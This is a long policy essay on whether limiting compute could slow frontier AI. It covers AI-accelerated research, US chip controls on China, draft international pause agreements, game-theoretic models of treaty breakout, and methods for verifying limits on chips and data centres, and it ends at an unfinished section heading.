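GPT-4.5 was the best of the four OpenAI models at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable because of their reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but the later model scored 140 and the earlier one 130. These improvements did not require a better pretrained model. They came largely after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so their study, which is the best evidence that algorithms depend on scale, leaves out one of the main recent sources of progress.

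Anthropic also said it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs.

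In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that developers outside a monitoring scheme may soon have enough compute to build dangerous models. That would make it harder to slow AI by limiting the size of training runs. A reply points out that the post's claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more compute.

The figure covers only the training of released models, so we can infer less from it about the effect of a general chip shortage. Developers also need compute for experiments, including the many that fail. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute. Anthropic may need enormous numbers of chips to discover methods that then let each training run use fairly little compute. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research.

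### When AI does the research

Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, but if AI systems can do their work, a developer could expand its research staff by running more copies. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, if compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, the research workforce would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep progress on course. No company could hire that fast (OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6-fold a year), but AI workers might make up the difference.

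Suppose AI help doubled the speed of research assumed in the first table, so that each year brought two years' worth of efficiency gains, or 36-fold. A 1,000-fold gain would then take 1.8 years even if compute grew only 1.25-fold a year, which is faster than in the table's first row despite the shortage of compute.

METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so something like this doubling may have begun there. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that it was AI's own help with research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, though it has not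 made its analysis of bottlenecks public.

Some of the measured acceleration may not be real. METR warned that it might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast gains in the public models' research abilities.

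METR's result is some evidence against the view that progress is proportional to compute growth. That view could still be right if Anthropic had greatly increased its compute for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute does not rule out. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage would force a developer to choose among running more of these systems, giving each one more experiments, and serving the customers who fund the work.

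The extreme possibility is a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson explains that in many models this depends on r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the AIs doing the research better by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. Progress then speeds up, and cutting the supply of new chips would slow developers only briefly. If r is below 1, progress keeps slowing, and the same cut would slow developers greatly.

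*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how compute could still limit AI progress. In an extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might invent a decade's worth of methods in a month, but most would be useless until developers had accumulated more chips. Nobody knows how close today's methods are to this case. Restricting compute would probably be more useful before AI takes over most of the research than afterwards, because human researchers cannot multiply to make up for missing chips.

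### Chip controls on China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Like American stem-cell scientists after 2001, Chinese developers didn't choose the limit and badly want the technology, so the controls are a useful test of how a chip shortage affects AI development.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. But Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average.

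The institute attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. That estimate relies on little evidence. According to ChinaTalk, followers have other advantages, such as copying methods that have already worked and buying training data after the price has dropped. ChinaTalk also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer, because American companies hold back their best models for a while and Chinese companies tend not to.

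If Chinese models stay seven months behind American ones, they are improving just as fast. The controls seem to have worked like the one-off loss of chips in the arithmetic above, putting Chinese developers months behind without stopping their growth. Since China might have had less compute than the United States anyway, the controls may not have caused the whole lag.

The Chinese case may also understate what a worldwide shortage would do. Chinese developers can learn from American models, but if everyone were short of chips, no one would have a better-equipped leader to follow. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's latest safeguards may have reduced the data taken by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Chinese companies may also soon lose access to rented chips. If copying and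 renting matter as much as these estimates suggest, the Chinese lag should grow over the next year or two, unless the companies find ways around the new barriers.

Denying China chips has also given it a strong reason to make its own. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers prefer Western chips, partly because the software for domestic ones is unreliable, but can train on domestic chips at extra cost. Huawei's biggest problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power would fall from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold.

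Chip exports to China could close part of this gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The controls therefore delay China only as long as Washington keeps them.

American developers have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, so if they gave up half of it, they would still have eight times as much. By the institute's reasoning, this would shorten their 13-month lead by only about three months. That estimate covers a single cut, and the lead would shrink further if Chinese compute then grew faster than American compute.

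### Are investors or voters cutting AI's money?

Governments may not have to impose a cut if investors lose patience. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, which Reuters linked to doubts about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

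A fall in share prices does not by itself reduce investment. When one investor sells a share to another at a lower price, the company loses no cash, and the chips it already owns keep running. Lower prices hurt a company that needs to raise money, because it must sell more shares to get the same amount, and lenders may become nervous. Employees also find shares less attractive as pay. A slump would therefore reduce spending on compute only if it lasted long enough to change what companies could borrow, raise or earn.

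Anthropic could still raise money two weeks after the November fall, when it sold shares to the public in the largest such offering in history. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion. That would cover about four and a half years of compute and infrastructure at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. But its spending is rising quickly, and was higher in those six months than in all of 2025.

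AI companies' funding shows some signs of strain. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic is likely to get a junk credit rating, which would make its borrowing more expensive, and that OpenAI's share sale may slip to 2027. OpenAI blames the delay partly on economic conditions, but also on regulation and its need to prepare safety measures.

Actual spending was still growing in the most recent figures, which run to the end of September. In late November the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth to an annual rate of 4.3 percent, and Axios attributed the revision partly to business investment in AI. The worst of the fall in shares came after September, so these figures can't show whether companies have since cut their plans. Even if companies stopped increasing their budgets, their stock of chips would keep growing for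 a while because they would buy new ones faster than old ones wore out.

Voters have opposed new data centres more directly. By CNBC's count, 41 local measures to restrict them were on ballots in 10 states on 3 November 2026. The industry lost nearly all of these votes. Capital B, a news site, found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Few of these complaints concern the dangers of advanced AI, but blocking data centres for any reason leaves less room for chips.

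A local vote against a data centre applies to only one place, so the developer can look for another town, state or country. Moving takes time and money, especially if the developer has already arranged a power supply. So far, local refusals have mostly affected where data centres are built, but they could slow the growth of compute across the industry if developers ran out of good sites.

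## Draft agreements to halt frontier AI, and how long one could hold

Voters and investors could slow AI unintentionally, but several groups have drafted plans for governments to do so deliberately. Governments would agree to stop before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. No government has adopted any of these plans, but drafting an agreement requires settling details that a call for a pause can leave vague, such as which computers the agreement covers and what would end it.

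### The fullest draft

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and either of the two could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

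The draft limits training by the number of operations a computer performs. Developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be free of controls. The ceiling is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and Anthropic gave 10²⁶, a hundred times the ceiling, as an upper bound for most of its 2026 models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

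Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a monitored site, a rule meant to prevent secret training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would register new chips and track down existing ones, since even a small hidden share of today's stock could be enough for a dangerous project.

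The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable general AI. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. Within three years the limit would be below one chip, and governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would still allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

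Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could move from diplomacy to sanctions and then to disrupting the project. The NPT's nuclear powers promise not to help other countries get the bomb, but members of this coalition would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop a violator.

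Governments are not ready to sign any of this, so the draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds limits as political support grows.

Scher and colleagues expect the main threats to be a country outside the agreement and a secret project in a member country. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to race. A member could also break out openly and quickly, because the draft leaves existing chips running. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might make a breakout take a decade or more, but people would also lose useful AI services.

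The draft also relies on governments acting before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that limiting training alone will soon not be enough.

### What a pause is for, and what would end it

Under the draft, the halt lasts until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One possible condition for ending it is that alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend, has had years of successes and experts agree that its methods work. Others are strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored AI project. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough.

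The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to use a pause differently. In its scenario *AI 2040*, or Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps. The United States and China locate nearly all AI chips and put them in data centres that both can audit. Companies then keep improving AI up to a limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend the following years using those AIs, under heavy guard, to solve alignment.

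Plan A identifies risks in a long halt as well as a short one. The agreement may collapse, as arms treaties have. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might reach a decisive lead after a decade or so. Chips and methods will also improve until a small laboratory can train a dangerous model. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, who wants an outright ban on superintelligence, warns in Persuasion that these improvements could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

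In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's creators reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If the risk stayed the same each year, only one slowdown in four would survive for twenty years. The ABM and INF treaties both lasted longer, but famous treaties tend to be the more durable ones, so relying on a halt to last for decades is risky.

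The same post argues that what researchers do during a pause matters more than its length. Its author gives a well-run ten-year Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, a crude ten-year cap on compute 50 percent, and no slowdown 20 percent. These are personal guesses by someone who helped design the plan. The reasoning is more persuasive: safety research on weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and a pause lets developers use safer methods that need more compute without falling behind competitors.

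Members of an agreement need a way to decide when they have achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight earlier agreements, including START and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none defined success. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke then graded possible conditions for raising a limit on training compute.

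| Condition for raising the limit | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects national sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Some of these conditions would be easy to manipulate. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an AI incident, and a country whose membership in the global project was required could keep the limit in force by refusing to join. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but experts disagree on how to measure it.

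Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out how to make further development safe. If the members cannot agree on its proposals, they may extend the limit by two years or end it. Extending it requires agreement, so a deadlock would end the limit, much as inaction ended New START. A member could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

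### Why the time to respond runs out

An agreement's expiry date is of little use if members stop complying before then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals would find a pause worth keeping. Even if both comply, the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Each month, the follower advances by

its own research + a share of the remaining gap.

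The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. Suppose the leader has stopped with a 100-point lead, and each month the follower's own research adds 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. The follower gains 16.7 points in the first month, and at that rate it would catch up in six months. But it has less to learn as the gap narrows, and with 20 points left it gains only about 6 a month, so catching up takes 12 months.

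If both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, the capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later can close it sooner. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research could go twice as fast after a year. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower cheats from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has that long to respond, provided it can restart its own programme immediately.

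The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the letters of the repeated game described earlier, the payoffs are T = 3.2 for a successful breakout, R = 2.5 if both hold back and P = 1 if both race. If the leader discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and both sides get P. Cheating therefore does not pay if

chance of discovery in time ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

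If monitoring would discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). For that chance to reach 32 percent, m × w must be at least 0.383, so having half as much time doubles the discovery rate needed.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than its gain from cooperation, which is R − P, or 1.5. The most monitoring they will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556, and the shortest window this can protect is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

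Gan varies the assumptions for a pause that is due to last 36 months.

| Case | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

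Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous. That raises R, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to its planned end. By month 31.8, a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

More equal rivals have less time because their progress depends less on diffusion. As the follower catches up, it gains less from diffusion, but its own research continues and speeds up as compute grows. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, even at the start. If the two are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation never begins if a six-month lead is enough to win, but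 it lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes a 12-month lead.

This complicates McGuire's rule that rivals limit a critical technology only when they are about equal, because equality may make a treaty harder to keep even as it makes one easier to sign. Plan A would bring the two countries closer to equal, since it involves publishing research methods and letting China catch up considerably on chips.

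### How far to trust the dates

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence shows how governments value survival or control.

The lag in Gan's main example is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones, but the assumption about compute looks too favourable to cooperation. The follower does its own research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16-fold American advantage implies about 6 percent. In the closest case Gan calculated, about 7 percent, cooperation ends in month 8 instead of month 18.9.

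The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. In the main example, governments believe that racing carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, although the figure is 80 percent in the rest of the model. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

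The monitoring in this model deters cheating by making it unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A government that thought one breakout could end the world would want far more protection than this.

However, the model may exaggerate how much a follower can gain by cheating. It treats the leader as beaten once the follower passes it. In the main example, a leader that failed to notice the breakout and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. The breakout benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead to do lasting damage.

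Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the risk that inspection poses to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk would reduce what governments gained from an agreement and make it end sooner. False alarms could do the same. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because each side would have future agreements to lose.

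The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. The window shrinks in every version that has one, because more chips let a cheater do the same work in less time.

### Would capping chip production stop the clock?

Growing compute shortens the time a pause could hold, so governments could try to extend that time by limiting new chips. The figures below come from applying Gan's equations to a five-year pause, the length in Plan A, and varying only how fast compute grows.

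| Compute during the pause | Follower's catch-up time after five years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 1.1 months |
| Grows about 1.6-fold a year | 7 months |
| Factories repeat the previous year's output | Nearly 10 months |
| No new chips | 15 months |

The second row is roughly the growth that Plan A projects for the later 2030s, so the follower's window would shrink more slowly during its pause than Gan estimates. In the third row, factories keep working but cannot expand. When compute quadruples every year, three quarters of the chips at the end of a year are new. Repeating that year's output for five more years would make the stock less than five times as large, while continued quadrupling would make it about 1,000 times as large. Freezing the factories' output would therefore keep the follower's window above 6.89 months. Stopping production completely would keep it at about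 15 months from the first day.

That result is encouraging for a cap, but it covers only chips. Better methods would also help anyone who cheats, and nobody knows how fast methods will improve. Plan A is meant to slow the search for new methods, but it would publish any that people find, so a secret project could use them. Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids more of this problem by banning the research, but it would do more harm to science. A cap would also have to cover both countries, since the leader could cheat too.

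### The jump after a pause

Extra chips would be dangerous even if nobody cheated in secret, because an open collapse of the agreement would free them for a race. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. Under the plan, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Developers would also have a stock of banned methods ready to use.

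This would make the pause less stable, since a country that feared a sudden breakout might try to move first. How much it would add to the overall risk depends on what would happen without a pause. If racing today would almost certainly end in disaster, a faster race later adds little danger. But if progress today would be gradual because chips are scarce, the pause could cause an explosion that would not otherwise happen.

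*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges that unused compute could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all. It still favours adding chips, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas and the extra compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient models. To prevent a jump in AI capabilities, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side would destroy those data centres as it withdrew, leaving both with smaller reserves that preserved the old balance of power.

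Forethought doubts that governments would go through with this. They would have to detect a violation and respond within days, perhaps hours. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also deter enforcement here, since a government that destroyed the violator's data centres might lose its own. Governments seem more likely to hold back than to follow through, given how reluctant they have been to punish much smaller violations.

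A better defence of pausing is that people would learn something in the meantime. In Gan's model, which includes the faster restart, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause with safety research, and to 7 percent after 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for racing. The model also assumes that safety research keeps producing results at a steady rate, which a pause would have to demonstrate.

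Forethought leans towards capping chips and factories first and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Those methods could leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might be harder to understand than larger ones built on older methods. But governments that started with a cap could add chips later, while governments that built first and changed their minds would have to persuade the owners to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

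## Whether limits on AI could be checked

In Gan's model, governments can pay for more monitoring when they need it. But for some limits on AI, nobody yet knows how to monitor compliance, however much governments spend. Governments have been checking limits on nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, so people who design checks for AI usually start from that experience.

### What made nuclear limits checkable

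*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right kind is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are fairly rare and give off radiation, so they are unusually easy to track. Much of the inspectors' work is simple. They count containers, tip them to test their weight, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals that show tampering.

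The IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of noticing if a state diverts enough of the most sensitive material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Random sampling makes this affordable. If a state had taken material from 5 percent of its containers, the chance that careful tests on n random containers would catch it is about

1 − 0.95^n.

That reaches 90 percent at 45 tests, whether the store holds 1,000 containers or 10,000.

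Missiles were large enough to count. Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of where theirs were, checked the lists by satellite, and sent inspectors to declared sites 10 to 28 times a year, depending on the treaty. They also posted monitors outside three missile factories to examine anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. A network of 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear explosions and the particles they release into the air. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

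Inspection rights grew slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles in 1987, before they accepted them for long-range ones. In the IAEA's early years, governments would have considered short-notice inspections an unacceptable intrusion on their sovereignty.

Baker finds that the strongest system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure, but hardly any country has tested these systems by cheating. The IAEA's older, weaker system missed hidden sites in Iran and Libya as well as the Iraqi and Syrian ones. Even now the agency finds such sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services. It is much better at confirming what governments declare than at finding what they hide, and checks on AI would probably have the same weakness.

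Baker is cautiously optimistic that checks on large-scale AI training would be no harder than the checks governments have already accepted for nuclear weapons, provided that governments prepare. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and a modest early inspection system that they could strengthen quickly after a scare, as they strengthened the IAEA's after Iraq.

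### Tracking chips from the factory

Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and counting new ones is probably the easiest check. Inspectors would record how many chips each factory makes, who buys them and where they go. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think it is feasible today to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

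No treaty yet checks limits on AI, but American export controls have produced some of the tools for doing so. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that newer cloud companies outside the United States, which rent out its chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal goes to a chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A slow answer is harder to interpret because networks also cause delays.

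The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the two counts cover similar chips, the software covers about half a percent of them. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery, but has not said what happens to those who refuse to cooperate.

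American law may soon require more. The Chip Security Act, still a bill, would make chipmakers track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect a banned user has obtained any. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers want to attach this and similar proposals to the annual defence bill. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would require exported chips to carry a mechanism to detect illegal diversion.

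Some available checks are less technical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established and random requests to send chips back for examination as a new idea. These methods detect violations but don't prevent them. Governments could try them out under export controls before an international agreement depended on them.

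Tracking reveals where a country's computers are and how many it has. This information is sensitive, but Baker notes that nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Chipmakers object more strongly to controls that could disable a chip from afar. In 2025 Nvidia argued that such a "kill switch" would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Tracking doesn't require a kill switch, so an agreement could leave one out, which might make it easier to reach.

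These tools also serve only one side. Nvidia's software helps an American company answer to American officials, and it does not cover chips made by China. A treaty would need inspectors in both Chinese and Taiwanese factories, and records that the American and Chinese governments both trusted. Many chips have also got past existing controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC despite the restrictions.

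### Finding large data centres

A register of new chips would not include those that companies already own, so inspectors would also have to find existing data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

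Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch AI has located data centres holding only about 15 percent of the chips, using permits, company documents and satellite pictures. But it looked only for the largest sites, and governments have spies, better satellites and the power to demand records.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment distinguishes them from warehouses. They may miss smaller data centres, because many more ordinary buildings have a similar size and power use. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower than what satellites can reliably detect. Governments would have to rely mostly on sales records, informers and intelligence work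 to enforce that rule.

Satellites reveal little about what a data centre does, so they raise few of the security concerns that inspectors do. States already accept being watched from space. One of the first things negotiators agreed in the New START talks was that neither side would interfere with the other's satellites.

### Confirming what declared chips are doing

A data centre looks much the same whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to tell the difference. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips that log what they run, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. In principle, each could reveal violations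 without the others, so the system could still work if one failed.

Under the sensor method, the owner declares every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust. They then estimate from the chips' power use how much work the chips did, and compare that with the declared total. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to 8 × 10²⁴, the owner has to explain the other 2 × 10²⁴, which is twice the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

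But a 10 percent error in the power estimate would be as large as that limit. The method therefore suits rules about very large training runs better than stricter rules. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of chips for months.

Some chips already have the basic security features, and whistleblower programmes could start without new technology. But Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably get around the equipment-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. Each country will also suspect the other of rigging the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes instead checking the data that enters and leaves a whole data centre, without requiring a processor that both sides trust.

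These checks come closest to a company's most valuable secrets, including its models, its code and its customers' data, so the trade-off between transparency and security is severe. Arms inspectors have handled a version of this trade-off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. The equivalent for AI would be a program that examined a company's records and reported to inspectors only whether the company had complied. Nobody has yet built one that rival governments would trust.

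It is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check a partial limit, although a total halt costs far more. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site at one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. Better workload checks would let companies keep useful services running, which would make governments more willing to sign a treaty.

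Interest in building these checks is growing. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by amodo, a developer of such tools. In November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, called for both countries to take part in the research so that each could trust the results. The paper describes some existing methods as more mature than others.

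### Why smaller clusters come to matter

Algorithmic progress makes limits on AI harder to check over time. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many of the same chips it would take to train that model in the same time if better methods divided the compute needed by three or by six each year.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
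| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 77 |
| 5 | 410 | 13 |

Satellites can reliably find a cluster of 10,000 chips. At the threefold rate, the dangerous project needs fewer chips than that shortly after the second year, and at the sixfold rate after about 16 months. It drops below the draft agreement's 16-chip limit after eight years at the threefold rate, or five at the sixfold rate. Better chips would shorten these times.

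Of the three hardware checks, finding hidden clusters would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still count new chips at the factory and watch declared sites, because they can do both chip by chip, though the cost would rise. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring declared sites, and less to finding hidden ones.

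Scher and colleagues included a research ban in their draft to slow this shrinkage. How long a hardware limit stays useful may therefore depend on a research ban, which is much harder to check.

### Watching research

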